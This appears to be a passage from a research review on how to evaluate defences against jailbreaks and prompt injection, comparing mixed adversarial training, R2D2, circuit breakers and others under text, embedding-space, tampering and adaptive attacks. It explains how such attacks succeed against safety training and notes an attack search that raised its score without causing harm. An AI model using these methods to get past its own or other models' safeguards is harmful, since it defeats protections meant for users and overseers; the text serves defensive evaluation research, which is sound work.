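It first picks a paraphrase $x'$, then runs the embedding attack from there to find $\delta$. By default, half of the training batches start from a paraphrase and half from the plain request. The paraphrase is meant to start the search in a region that small changes to the original request would never reach, so that the embedding attack can explore nearby points.

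*MIXAT* compared mixed training with training on paraphrases and embedding attacks separately, at nine ratios of the two. Separate training left a higher at-least-one rate at eight of them. At the default ratio the difference was small, with 22.5% for separate training and 15% for mixed training, or three behaviours. With paraphrases in 20% of batches, the rates were 72.5% and 20%.

A comparison of three Zephyr models, all on the same short training schedule, shows more directly what each ingredient does:

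| Training input | GCG | PAP | Hand-written | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests with embedding attack | 12.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 75.0% |
| Paraphrases without embedding attack | 55.0% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases with embedding attack | 2.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

Adding the embedding attack to paraphrase training nearly closes the gap on suffixes, and adding paraphrases to embedding-attack training closes the gap on persuasion. Because this comparison changes one part of the training at a time, as few in this literature do, it is good evidence that the coverage of the training attacks caused the difference, at least for Zephyr.

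The default mixed model's 15% at-least-one rate represents six behaviours. GCG broke five and hand-written templates broke two, with one behaviour in common, while the other five conditions broke none. All the remaining failures therefore came from attack families whose text was absent from training. Putting GCG attacks into 10% of the training mix cut GCG's successes from five to one and halved the at-least-one rate, but increased training time from about two hours to 16 on the same hardware. A drop from five to one could be luck, but the same change on Llama 3 cut GCG's successes from nine to one.

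The 15% is approximate. The paper's text gives 12.5%, and three runs of the attacks against one mixed model gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. In a wider test on 240 behaviours, without GCG or hand-written templates, at least one attack succeeded on 6.7% of behaviours, compared with 0% for the same attacks in the 40-behaviour test. The researchers also made most of their design choices on Zephyr, and their published comparisons of those choices use these same 40 test behaviours, which HarmBench's rules are meant to prevent. The effect on the result may be mild, since they didn't adopt the best-scoring ratio. Results on other models varied widely, from 7.5% on Qwen2.5 32B to 25% on Llama 3 8B and 52.5% on Mistral 7B, where GCG alone succeeded on 40% of behaviours.

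### A conflict over R2D2

R2D2's 7.5% on PAIR in the table above looks odd, because Zou and colleagues reported 59.9% for the same method. The difference is reversed for hand-written jailbreaks, where their paper reports 14.2% and *MIXAT* reports 45%.

| Source of R2D2's results | Behaviours | PAIR | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues, plain requests | 200 | 57.5% | 5.2% |
| Mazeika and colleagues, requests with a passage | 100 | 67.0% | 36.2% |
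| Zou and colleagues | 240 | 59.9% | 14.2% |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | 40 | 40.0% | not tested |
| *MIXAT* | 40 | 7.5% | 45.0% |

The two papers probably tested the same R2D2 checkpoint. *MIXAT* used the public file from the Center for AI Safety, where several of R2D2's developers work. Zou and colleagues don't identify their file, but three of them also worked on R2D2. *MIXAT* ran its models compressed to 4 bits by default, but in its checks on three other Zephyr models, compression changed PAIR's success rate by at most ten percentage points.

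The choice of behaviours doesn't explain the gap either. *MIXAT* used the first 40 HarmBench test behaviours that don't concern copyright, so its set mixes plain requests with requests that come with a passage of text. Based on HarmBench's figures, any typical mixture should give a rate between 57.5% and 67% for PAIR and between 5.2% and 36.2% for hand-written attacks. Both of *MIXAT*'s results fall outside those ranges. Xhonneux and colleagues also used the first 40 test behaviours, so their set must overlap heavily with *MIXAT*'s, yet they found 40%.

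All of these papers used HarmBench's classifier as the final judge, although Zou and colleagues also checked its decisions by hand.

For hand-written jailbreaks, the most likely explanation is that the papers count successes differently. HarmBench averages over all the attempts on a behaviour. In *MIXAT*, every success rate is a multiple of 2.5 points, even for PAP, which makes ten attempts on each of 40 behaviours. Averages over those 400 responses would rarely all be multiples of 2.5. *MIXAT* therefore probably counts a behaviour as broken if any attempt works, which would raise the rates for both hand-written templates and PAP. HarmBench's PAP figures for R2D2 are lower, at 20.7% on plain requests and 44.2% on requests with a passage, although it also used five persuasion strategies instead of ten. Confirming this explanation would require checking the evaluation code.

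Counting this way can only raise a rate, so it makes the low PAIR figure harder to explain. PAIR needs one language model to write the attacks and another to score them as it runs. HarmBench and *MIXAT* both used Mixtral 8x7B as the writer. HarmBench also replaced closed models with Mixtral inside its attacks, while *MIXAT* used GPT-4o as the scorer and accepted only the top score. The scores help determine when PAIR stops and which attempt it submits, so this difference could affect the results. Zou and colleagues give detailed settings for four of their other attacks but not for PAIR.

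Other results in *MIXAT* suggest that its PAIR search simply went badly against R2D2 on these behaviours. When the researchers reused PAIR prompts found by attacking a continuous model, the prompts worked against R2D2 on 20% of behaviours, more than PAIR achieved by searching against R2D2 directly. The researchers also tried PAIR on 40 harmful requests from XSTest, a dataset built mainly to detect over-refusal, and it succeeded against R2D2 87.5% of the time. PAIR results also vary a lot between runs. Three runs against the released continuous model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of behaviours, and *MIXAT* gives no repeat runs for R2D2.

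It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from chance, the scorer inside PAIR, or some detail of the set-up that none of the papers records. Settling this would require running PAIR repeatedly against R2D2 on the same 40 behaviours with both scorers. Until then, the higher figures deserve more weight, since three papers and the XSTest result all point to a real weakness.

The two papers also rank the defences in opposite orders, even though both used the same attack, PAIR. In Xhonneux and colleagues' test, PAIR did far better against R2D2 than against their continuous Zephyr model. In *MIXAT*, it succeeded 42.5% of the time against the continuous model and 7.5% of the time against R2D2. A single run of PAIR on 40 behaviours is weak evidence for ranking two defences.

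### When an unseen family is a close relative

HarmBench tested R2D2 on many more attacks than the usual three or four. R2D2 was trained only against GCG, so it had not seen PEZ, GBDA, UAT or AutoPrompt. Across all 400 text behaviours, these attacks succeeded 2.9%, 0.2%, 0% and 5.5% of the time, respectively. On that evidence, R2D2 generalises very well to unseen attacks.

But all four attacks optimise a string of tokens attached to the request, as GCG does, and Mazeika and colleagues had adapted them using lessons from GCG. Attacks in which a language model writes the prompt succeeded far more often, with success rates of 43.5% for a method that builds on earlier successful examples, 48% for PAIR and 60.8% for TAP. R2D2 had not been trained on any of these attacks either.

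Resisting the four relatives of GCG would be weak evidence of robustness even for a defence unrelated to GCG, because these attacks did no better than direct requests against the undefended Zephyr. Each succeeded on 60% to 63% of behaviours, compared with about 66% for direct requests.

A shared search method is one sign that a held-out attack family isn't really new to a defence, but testers can't rely on it alone, because attacks with different search methods can produce similar text. PAP, TAP and AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written templates, all search differently. Yet training on PAP paraphrases alone cut TAP's success rate on Zephyr from 85% to 5%, and AutoDAN's from 90% to 2.5%. The 0% success rates of PAIR and TAP against the mixed model are therefore less impressive than they look, and GCG and the hand-written templates are the harder test.

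Transfer between families measures more directly how closely they are related, but it depends on the model. *MIXAT* applied the same paraphrase training to Qwen2.5 32B. PAIR's success rate fell only from 97.5% to 92.5% and TAP's from 87.5% to 80%, while AutoDAN's rose from 17.5% to 55%. Families that had appeared closely related on a 7-billion-parameter model showed little transfer on this one. A tester therefore can't rely on a single list of distinct families for every defence.

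### Family-out tests in 2026

Three papers from 2026 hold out more families than the earlier work did, and each chose its training attacks on a different principle.

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tried to avoid choosing a training family. They instructed an attacking model to rewrite requests while keeping their intent, without giving it examples of jailbreaks or hints about style. They then trained it by reinforcement learning against Llama 3.1 8B. The reward multiplies a score for getting past the defence by a score for keeping the intent, so a rewrite that gets an answer by dropping the harmful part scores almost nothing. They then trained the defender to refuse about 800 harmful requests and about 800 successful rewrites, mixing in harmless conversations at the final stage.

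They tested it on PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, PAP and translation into four low-resource languages. The requests came from JailbreakBench and BeaverTails, another collection of harmful prompts, with 100 from each. The average StrongREJECT score fell by 43.2%. This score isn't a success rate. It is

$$\frac{(1-r)(c+s-2)}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ and $s$ rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer is. It can therefore fall because the answers get vaguer, without any more refusals.

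The gains varied by attack. Scores fell most for TAP, AutoDAN and PAP, and by only 20% to 28% for PAIR. The translation attack's score on JailbreakBench rose from 0.040 to 0.115, a slightly worse result for the defender. In a separate test with JailbreakBench's own judge, ready-made PAIR and GCG prompts never succeeded, while hand-crafted templates succeeded 27.8% of the time.

This pattern fits the worry that held-out attacks may be close relatives of the training attacks. Markasserithodi and colleagues expected their attacker to discover fictional settings, personas, hypothetical scenarios and academic pretexts, and they argue that AutoDAN, PAP and TAP draw on the same building blocks. If so, training had already exposed the defender to much of what those three attacks do. The training didn't help against translation, which changes the language but not the framing. Still, they report that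 an otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed attack family failed to generalise to the five held-out attacks, which supports their main claim that a broad range of training attacks matters.

If role-play appears in training only around harmful requests, a model may learn to refuse role-play itself. To avoid this, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, placed the same seven kinds of wrapper, such as role-play or translation, around both harmful and harmless requests. They used 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests to make 5,750 training examples, including some harmful requests without a wrapper. The model learns to restate a wrapped request without its wrapper before responding to it.

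They built two defences on this data. WIFA-Boost adds a second round of training that favours safety. A-GCRT penalises the model when its leaning towards refusal varies between wrappers around the same request. They tested both on 15 attack families that were absent from training and on two searches fitted to each model: GCG, and a random search that needs no gradients. The averages over three base models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) were:

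| Test | Original models | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 unseen families | 47.2% | 9.7% | 12.4% |
| GCG, fitted to each model | 47.1% | 8.9% | 21.8% |
| Random search, fitted to each model | 49.6% | 12.7% | 21.3% |

The two defences look almost equal on the 15 families, but GCG succeeds more than twice as often against A-GCRT as against WIFA-Boost. The contrast is sharpest on Mistral, where the rates on unseen families are 17.4% and 17.5%, but random search succeeds on 26% of behaviours against WIFA-Boost and 38% against A-GCRT. Testing only on the 15 families would have given no reason to prefer WIFA-Boost for safety on that model.

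Fitted searches such as GCG are also more convincing hold-outs than the 15 families. The count of 15 doesn't show how much those families differ from the seven training wrappers, whereas an optimised string is clearly different from a wrapper. The drop on GCG from 47.1% to 8.9%, with no suffixes in training, is hard to explain by similarity between the training and test attacks.

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) used far less training data in *ATTENTIONSWITCH*. They left the model's weights unchanged and learned to turn up or down the output of some attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Their smallest training set had 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones, with the harmful prompts divided equally among plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. They tested on 2,115 new harmful prompts from nine attacks, six of which were not in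 the training data.

OpenChat-3.5 rejected 43.2% of these prompts before training and 91.6% after. With 60 harmful training prompts, it rejected 97.4%. Llama 3.1 rose from 87.5% to 99.6% with the smaller set, though it had much less room to improve. Five examples per family can hardly teach a model the details of an attack. The method plausibly strengthens the model's existing general tendency to refuse, in which case the choice of training families may matter less here than it did for R2D2.

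The overall rate combines attacks used in training with new ones, and the six new attacks are new only to the extent that they differ from the three in training. Obidov and colleagues' own survey describes GCG as an improvement on AutoPrompt's search and GCG-M as an extension of GCG to several prompts and models, so testing on one of these attacks after training on another would largely repeat the training family.

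The paper's comparison with ordinary fine-tuning also shows that a family-out test can give a useless model a high score. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the same 30 prompts produced a rejection rate of 98.7%, close to the new method's 99.6%. But the fine-tuned model accepted only 4.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 98% for the new method.

### Averages and at-least-one rates

Once a test covers several families, someone has to combine the results. Suppose that $F$ families attack the same $n$ behaviours. Let $s_{if}$ be 1 if family $f$ breaks behaviour $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_f$ be the success rate of family $f$. The two usual summaries are

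$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}p_f,\qquad \text{at least one}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_f s_{if}.$$

The average describes an attacker who picks one family at random. The at-least-one rate describes an attacker who tries them all, which is closer to what a determined person would do. Success rates for separate families limit the at-least-one rate without fixing it:

$$\max_f p_f\;\le\;\text{at least one}\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\ \sum_{f}p_f\Big).$$

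The share of behaviours broken by at least one attack family is no lower than the highest rate for a single family and no higher than the sum of all the rates, capped at 100%. It is at the lower limit if one family breaks everything that the others break. If the rates add up to no more than 100%, it is at the upper limit when no two families break the same behaviour. For R2D2 in *MIXAT*, the limits are 65% and 100%. The actual rate was 77.5%, which means that the other attacks together broke only five behaviours that PAP had missed.

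For the seven conditions in *MIXAT*, the two summaries give quite different impressions:

| Training | Average | Worst single family | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 21.1% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases | 22.1% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Continuous | 20.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Latent (SFT) | 18.6% | 30.0% | 52.5% |
| Mixed | 2.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

The top four defences have averages within four points of one another, and all look fairly good next to Zephyr's 90%. This is misleading, because their at-least-one rates are all above 50%. Only the separate rates show that R2D2 and the paraphrase-trained model have opposite weaknesses.

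Adding weak attacks also lowers the average attack success rate, which makes a model look safer. In HarmBench's results for R2D2, the average for PAIR and TAP is 54%, but including the four relatives of GCG lowers it to 20% for the same model. Adding an attack can never lower the at-least-one rate.

That same property makes at-least-one rates hard to compare between papers, because a longer list of attacks gives a higher number. The judge's mistakes also add up across attacks. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model facing seven attacks would still score $1-0.98^7$, or 13%. Such errors probably don't explain the mixed model's 15%, since five of its seven conditions produced no successes. The rate also depends on luck in the search. Over three runs of the attacks, the continuous model's rate was 70%, 40% and 55%.

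An average over many attack families doesn't show how many requests at least one family can break. WIFA-Boost's average attack success rate on Llama is 2.2% over 15 unseen families. If every family attacked the same requests, the share that at least one family could break could be anywhere from 2.2% to 33%.

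## Embedding-space or token-space attacks as the test

The held-out attack families compared so far all produce text. An embedding-space attack instead changes the vectors that represent the text inside the model. Continuous adversarial training uses these attacks to train models, but they can also serve as a test. Circuit breakers did very well on an embedding-space test in June 2024. A month later, two other researchers reran the test with a better attack, which succeeded on every behaviour.

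### Two search spaces

Suppose an attacker adds $S$ tokens to a request $x$. In a token-space attack, each of them has to come from the model's vocabulary $V$. The attacker looks for the sequence $a$ that makes an agreeable opening $\hat y$ most likely:

$$\min_{a\in V^{S}}\;-\log f_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)\,\Vert\,E(a)\big)$$

Here $E$ maps each token to its embedding and $\Vert$ joins two sequences end to end. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{90}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens.

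An embedding-space attack replaces $E(a)$ with a table $A$ of numbers that the attacker can set freely. The table has one row per added position and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the length of an embedding (4,096 in Llama 3 8B):

$$\min_{A\in\mathbb R^{S\times d}}\;-\log f_\theta\big(\hat y\mid E(x)\,\Vert\,A\big)$$

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, put no limit on $A$ because they wanted to know the worst a model would do. Without a limit, the input can be anything. Continuous adversarial training limits the change to each token's embedding to a size $\epsilon$, which keeps the input close to the original text when $\epsilon$ is small.

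The second problem is much easier to solve, because an attacker who can change embeddings by any amount can follow the gradient directly, while GCG has to test many candidate token swaps. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted the passes in their implementations of both attacks. GCG used between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes and up to 50 backward passes, while the embedding attack used 600 of each.

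Because of this freedom, the solution almost never corresponds to text. Llama 3's vocabulary gives about 128,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which would contain about $10^{1233}$ points even if each coordinate could take only two values. The loss does not favour the few points that stand for tokens, and a search that starts from real tokens leaves them at the first step. An attacker could round each vector to the nearest token afterwards, but the rounding may well undo whatever made the attack work.

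### The circuit breaker result, step by step

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found the low success rates in the original embedding test suspicious, because in other fields an attack with no size limit on continuous inputs should always succeed. They reused the published models, code and judge, but changed three things about the attack.

- **Optimiser.** The original attack used plain gradient descent, in which the size of each step depends on the size of the gradient. Schwinn and Geisler found the results very sensitive to the learning rate, which scales the steps. They switched to the signed steps used in continuous adversarial training, which move every number by the same amount however small its gradient is, and they kept the original learning rate.
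- **Starting point.** The original search began from meaningless filler. The models would produce the agreeable opening and then carry on with more filler instead of an answer. The new search began from a meaningful instruction, which the researchers wrote once and did not refine.
- **Number of responses.** The new attack collected a response after every five steps of the search, 20 in all for each request. A behaviour counted as broken if any of the 20 was harmful.

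| Attack | Mistral + circuit breakers | Llama 3 + circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| New optimiser and starting point, 20 responses | 100% | 100% |

The models and the judge stayed the same, so the attack caused the reversal. It's harder to tell how much each of the three changes to the attack contributed. The optimiser and the starting point changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. The extra responses added 43 points on Mistral and 48 on Llama 3, but they were added last, when the attack was already stronger.

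They might have achieved a lot without the other two changes. If each response had succeeded independently at the original rates, the chance of at least one success in 20 would have been

$$1-(1-0.157)^{20}=97\%\quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-0.096)^{20}=87\%.$$

The real figures would be lower, perhaps much lower, because some requests are harder than others and all 20 responses come from the same search. Running the original attack with 20 responses per request would have answered this question. Some related evidence comes from the earlier work on undefended models, where Schwinn and colleagues raised a success rate from 68.5% to 100% just by prompting the model repeatedly during the search.

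A best-of-20 rule also gives the judge 20 chances to produce a false positive on each request, so Schwinn and Geisler checked its decisions by hand. They found one false positive among 20 randomly chosen responses, but it did not inflate the attack's success rate because other responses to the same request really were harmful. Among 20 responses that the judge had passed as harmless, they found three that it should have flagged. They concluded that the judge had probably not overestimated the attack's success. The samples were small, however, and the 95% Wilson interval for one error in 20 runs from 1% to 24%.

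### What a test that breaks every model can show

The same attack also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral 7B, none of which had circuit breakers. The Mistral version was a base model with no safety training.

The result refutes the claim that circuit breakers withstand unlimited embedding attacks. It can't show that circuit breakers are useless, or rank them against R2D2 or any other defence, because a test that gives every model the same score would also give that score to a much better defence.

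The weaker, original attack succeeded far more often against R2D2 than against circuit breakers, and least often against Cygnet. It's unclear how much of this ranking reflects safety. The original optimiser worked well on the undefended Mistral, so circuit breakers had made its search harder. But a different optimiser and starting point recovered about half of the drop in success rate with no extra compute, so part of the apparent robustness came from a search badly suited to these models.

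To rank defences with an embedding attack, a tester has to limit the attack's strength, for example by capping the size of the change to the embeddings, the number of steps or the number of responses. These limits should be the same for every model, but the learning rate should probably be set separately for each one, because a rate that works on one model may fail on another. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing how well safety training survives tampering with a model's weights or activations, searches for good attack settings separately for each combination of model and attack.

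The re-evaluation also changes the averages reported by Zou and colleagues, which included the embedding attack as one of ten conditions. Changing that attack's score to 100% raises the circuit-breaker average from 9.8% to 18.2% on Mistral and from 3.8% to 12.9% on Llama 3. If the original models would also have reached 100%, which seems safe to assume, the relative improvement falls from 87% to 77% on Mistral and from 90% to 68% on Llama 3. These averages are only a rough guide because the new score allows 20 responses and the others don't. Circuit breakers still look far better than no defence because of the other nine conditions.

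### Is the threat model fair?

Zou and colleagues described the embedding attack in their own results table as "an unrealistically strong threat model". Schwinn and Geisler, on the other side, largely agree where proprietary models are concerned. Users of a hosted chatbot send text, which the company's servers convert into embeddings, and they cannot supply the vectors directly. A hosted model that fails only on inputs users cannot send is therefore safe from this attack in practice.

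Open-weight models are exposed to embedding-space attacks because anyone who downloads the weights can feed in any vectors they like. Schwinn and colleagues point out that an attacker can use this to produce dangerous or misleading material at scale on consumer hardware, without touching a company's interface. They also showed that the attacker doesn't need a new search for each request. They optimised one set of vectors on half of a collection of harmful requests and tested it on the other half. When they counted a success at any point during the search, the attack worked on close to 100% of the unseen requests for every model they tested. It took less computation than fine-tuning a model to remove its safety training, and worked at least as well.

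That comparison can also count against the embedding test, since anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them too. Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, estimated that the best available defences withstand fine-tuning on something like dozens of examples. If so, a model that resisted every embedding attack would still be only slightly safer against a determined attacker. The embedding test covers a real threat to open-weight models, but it leaves out fine-tuning, which is just as easy.

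A second argument applies to closed models as well. Every sequence of tokens has embeddings, so every text attack is also a permitted embedding attack. Writing $\mathcal L$ for the loss in both searches, it follows that

$$\min_{A\in\mathbb R^{S\times d}}\mathcal L(A)\;\le\;\min_{a\in V^{S}}\mathcal L\big(E(a)\big).$$

If even the best $A$ can't make the model produce the agreeable opening, no added text of the same length can either. Che and colleagues compare this kind of test to designing buildings for several times the expected load. Ordinary text attacks are less reassuring because they reveal only the failures that somebody managed to find, so they put only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave.

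The inequality is correct, but it has three limits. It compares true minima, and a real search may stop well short of its minimum, as it did in the first circuit breaker test. It covers only $S$ added tokens, not a much longer prompt or a whole conversation. It concerns only the probability of an opening, and a model may produce the opening and then fail to answer, as happened with the filler text.

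The guarantee also disappears once the attack has a size limit. A small region around a request's embeddings may contain no other real text, and a persuasive paraphrase will generally lie far outside it. Models trained on small embedding changes have proved weak against paraphrases. An embedding test of the same kind isn't held out for those models, because their training included that attack.

The remaining argument comes from image classification. An attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and a working classifier should then change its answer. A success rate well below 100% therefore suggests that the attack is broken. Schwinn and Geisler propose using unlimited embedding attacks as a similar sanity check on the evaluation, though they accept that the result from other fields may not carry over directly.

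The analogy with image classifiers may fail, for one, when a language model never learned how to do something dangerous. Pictures of dogs exist, so a classifier always has some input that it should label "dog". The language model may have no input that produces the dangerous answer, unless the attacker puts that answer into the input. Che and colleagues guarded against this by optimising a single change that had to work across many prompts, which leaves little room for including particular answers. If a model was trained on the internet and then taught to refuse, the knowledge is usually still there, and the analogy seems reasonable. A rate of 9.6% under an unlimited attack should have led the testers to look for a fault in the attack before they credited the defence.

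### Do embedding attacks predict text attacks?

An unrealistic test could still be useful for closed models if it predicted how they would do against realistic attacks. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested this on 33 small open models and 300 harmful requests. They first ran six text attacks, including GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and hand-written templates. These gave 727 prompts per request, and a request counted as broken if any prompt worked. A response counted as harmful only if two separate judge models agreed that it was.

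They then compared the results with three tests that need little compute: an embedding attack, prefilling, and making the request directly. The full set of text attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on one H100 graphics processor. The embedding attack took about five seconds, and the direct request took one.

The best linear correlation with the text attacks was 0.87, apparently for the embedding attack. Direct requests fitted a straight line poorly, and the researchers considered prefilling generally inferior. If the 33 models count as independent, the 95% interval for the 0.87 correlation is about 0.75 to 0.93. They aren't fully independent, since as many as a dozen came from stopping the training of one Llama 3 model at different points.

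Direct requests, however, came closest to ranking the models in the same order as the text attacks. Their Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.94, against 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. Kendall's $\tau$, which is easier to interpret, is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the tests agree on a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs. Direct requests had a $\tau$ of 0.83, so they agreed with the text attacks on about 92% of pairs. The other two tests agreed with the text attacks on roughly 80% and 87%.

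This weakens the case for using the embedding attack to rank models, because direct requests, the simplest test available, ranked them better. But direct requests need a large sample. Most models complied with fewer than 5% of them, so a small sample often gives several good models a score of zero. With fewer than 50 requests, the embedding attack ranked the models better. A very strong defence raises the same problem at any realistic sample size. Cygnet, for example, scored 0% on direct requests but failed often against human testers.

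Beyer and colleagues also applied circuit breakers to Llama 3 for between 1 and 300 training steps. The results of all three low-compute tests roughly tracked those of the text attacks, so a developer could use them to decide when to stop training. Choosing between two different defences is harder. A correlation across 33 models comes largely from the wide gap between undefended and well-defended models, and it may be of little help in comparing two models that are similarly robust.

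Che and colleagues looked at a wider range of tampering, including pruning (deleting the least important weights) and fine-tuning. Most of their evidence comes from unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B and saved each model at eight stages, which gave 65 models including one already published. They measured how far five text attacks and six tampering attacks raised the models' scores on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing gives 25%.

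Size-limited embedding attacks, attacks on hidden layers, pruning and harmless fine-tuning all correlated positively with the best text attack on each model, though less strongly than the text attacks correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97). These tampering attacks were most useful when added to text attacks. When the researchers predicted a model's worst result under text attacks from three other attacks, they explained 77% of the variation using text attacks alone and 82% when the three could include tampering attacks. Tampering attacks didn't consistently help predict average results.

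A stricter test used an attack that the UK AI Security Institute kept secret from the other researchers. Correlations with this attack were weaker. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated with it, but the paper does not list the embedding attack among the methods that did.

Fine-tuning on biology papers predicted the models' ranking poorly, but the better of two such attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. It did at least as well as the institute's secret attack on 60. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate of what text attacks might achieve could therefore use fine-tuning, even on a model that nobody outside the company will ever fine-tune.

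The choice between text and tampering attacks can also change which method looks best. The table gives biology scores for the best version of four methods:

| Method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

RMU is the earlier method that pushes activations in a fixed random direction, and ELM trains a model to write as if it didn't know the subject. Under text attacks, circuit breakers look almost perfect and beat RMU by six points. Under tampering, they lose nearly all their protection and trail RMU by nine points. Only TAR, which includes fine-tuning attacks in its training, holds up, but it leaves the model barely able to write, with a conversation score of 0.12 out of 1 compared with 0.78 for the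 original model.

These results all concern knowledge removal. When Che and colleagues repeated the analysis on nine Llama 3 models with different kinds of refusal training, including one with circuit breakers and one deliberately trained to comply with everything, they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of single-turn text attacks. With only nine models, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.87, so this result doesn't contradict the stronger one from the 33 models. Fine-tuning again did at least as well as the best of the five text attacks, except on the model trained to comply.

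They also ran Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. The tampering results did correlate with Cascade's success, although with only nine models, one or two extreme cases could produce that correlation. Tampering attacks did not generally do better than Cascade, so fine-tuning no longer gave a cautious estimate.

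## Fixed attacks or attackers that adapt to the defence

Schwinn and Geisler broke circuit breakers by tuning an embedding attack until it worked on those models. Attackers can also tune ordinary text to a defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this against 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

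### What a low rate can establish

A static test tries the same attacks on every defence, using a fixed list $A_i$ for each behaviour $y_i$. An adaptive test replaces the list with $S_i(M,B)$, the inputs that a search tries against the model $M$ when it has a budget $B$. The at-least-one rate is then

$$R_{\text{adaptive}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x\in S_i(M,B)}J\big(M(x),y_i\big).$$

If the judge is accurate, the success rate of either fixed or adaptive attacks is a lower bound on the worst case. A high rate therefore proves that the defence fails, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that it works.

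A low static rate is especially weak evidence, because $A_i$ is the same whatever the model has learned. A developer who trains on the list, or on similar attacks, may get a perfect score from a model that has only learned to recognise them. Such a model still offers some protection against people who copy old jailbreaks from the internet. An adaptive search can try other inputs once training has dealt with the known ones, so a low adaptive rate means that somebody looked for new weaknesses and didn't find many. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, and that the best result is a serious attempt to break it that fails.

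Many published tests fall between fixed and fully adaptive attacks. They run a standard search such as GCG afresh on each defended model, but keep its original objective and give it a modest budget. Zou and colleagues' original test of circuit breakers included several searches of this kind, so it wasn't limited to fixed attacks.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

All of Nasr and colleagues' attacks repeat the same loop: propose an input, score the result, keep the promising attempts and use them to make new ones. They ran the loop in four ways:

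- Gradient search swaps tokens, as GCG does.
- Reinforcement learning updates the weights of an attacking language model according to its scores.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite attempts from a stored pool.
- Human participants, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

No defence faced all four. The researchers picked whichever they thought most likely to work.

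Most of the 12 defences were prompts or filters placed around a model, but three involved training. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 100% of HarmBench behaviours against circuit breakers. It also succeeded in every test against StruQ, which trains a model to resist prompt injection.

The third trained defence, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned against prompt injection. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out tasks with tools and reads data that may contain an attacker's instructions. Evolutionary search raised this to 96%. Nasr and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's fixed attack themselves, on models with no other defence around them:

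| Model | Fixed attack | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |

MetaSecAlign's training seems to have removed most of the problem on the fixed attack, but under search MetaSecAlign hardly differs from the model it came from. The search used 80 scenarios, so the 95% Wilson interval is about 90% to 99% for a rate of 96%, and 95% to 100% for a rate of 100%. GPT-5 Mini has the best score in both columns, but no one could have predicted its 75% under search from its 0% on the fixed attack.

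Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing their attack success rates across defences. They followed each original paper's evaluation, so the benchmarks and attacks differ. The 100% for circuit breakers and the 96% for MetaSecAlign therefore don't show which defence is better. They also give no figure for an undefended model under the attack used on circuit breakers, so we can't tell whether circuit breakers slowed the attack at all.

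They checked all the successful attacks by hand, because a search that optimises a score may raise it without doing any harm. Their attacker did this during the StruQ experiments. The risk was particularly high for circuit breakers, where HarmBench's own classifier supplied part of the score.

They attribute the failures to training on a fixed set of attacks, which they say doesn't generalise, and argue that only attacks optimised inside the training loop give real robustness. *DARWIN* (2026) offers some support from a matched comparison of guard models, separate models that screen for unsafe content. A guard trained against an attacker that kept evolving caught 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, compared with 89.6% for one trained on a fixed set of the same size. Newly evolved attacks still got past guards trained either way.

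The explanation fits circuit breakers badly, though. Nasr and colleagues describe all three trained defences as learning from generated adversarial examples, but circuit breaker training uses no attacks. R2D2, which does optimise attacks during training, wasn't among the 12 defences.

### Several changes at once
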